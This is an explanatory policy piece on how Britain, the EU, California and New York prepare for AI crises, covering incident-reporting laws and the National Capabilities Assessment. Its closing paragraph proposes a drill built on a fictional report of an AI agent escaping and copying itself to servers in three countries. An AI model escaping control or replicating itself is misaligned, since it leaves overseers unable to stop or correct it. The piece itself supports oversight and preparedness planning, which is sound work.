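Britain's National Capabilities Assessment, which tests what the government could do in an emergency, is already a suitable place for AI crisis planning. In 2026 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work, led an assessment of all 23 national response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team challenged the results. Mengesha and colleagues consider the National Capabilities Assessment the only current British route to preparing for a sudden AI crisis, because the national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk. The risk assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an estimated likelihood below one in 100,000 a year.

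However, the assessment lacks a set of AI scenarios, and no named body is responsible for working out which capabilities departments would need in an AI crisis. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes possible worlds rather than tasks for government. When Mengesha and colleagues compared their scenarios with its five worlds, each scenario fitted at least two. Most were more plausible in the fast-moving "Take-off" world, and most were ruled out in "Slow Burn". British officials could therefore use the library without giving up their own view of the future, though a minister who expects slow progress would find it less persuasive.

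Two articles of the European Union's AI Act require companies to report serious incidents, but neither requires anyone to hold an exercise. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues say it has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the duty may have little practical effect before then. Article 55, which is more relevant to frontier AI, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

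California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which handles fires and earthquakes and so has more experience acting quickly than a typical technology regulator.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that all these rules assume someone in government can act usefully on a report. A drill could test this assumption. A developer might send the responsible office a fictional report on a Friday evening, saying that an agent had escaped and copied itself to servers in three countries. The organisers would record when someone read it, whom that person called, and whether anyone had the legal power to have the copies switched off before Monday.
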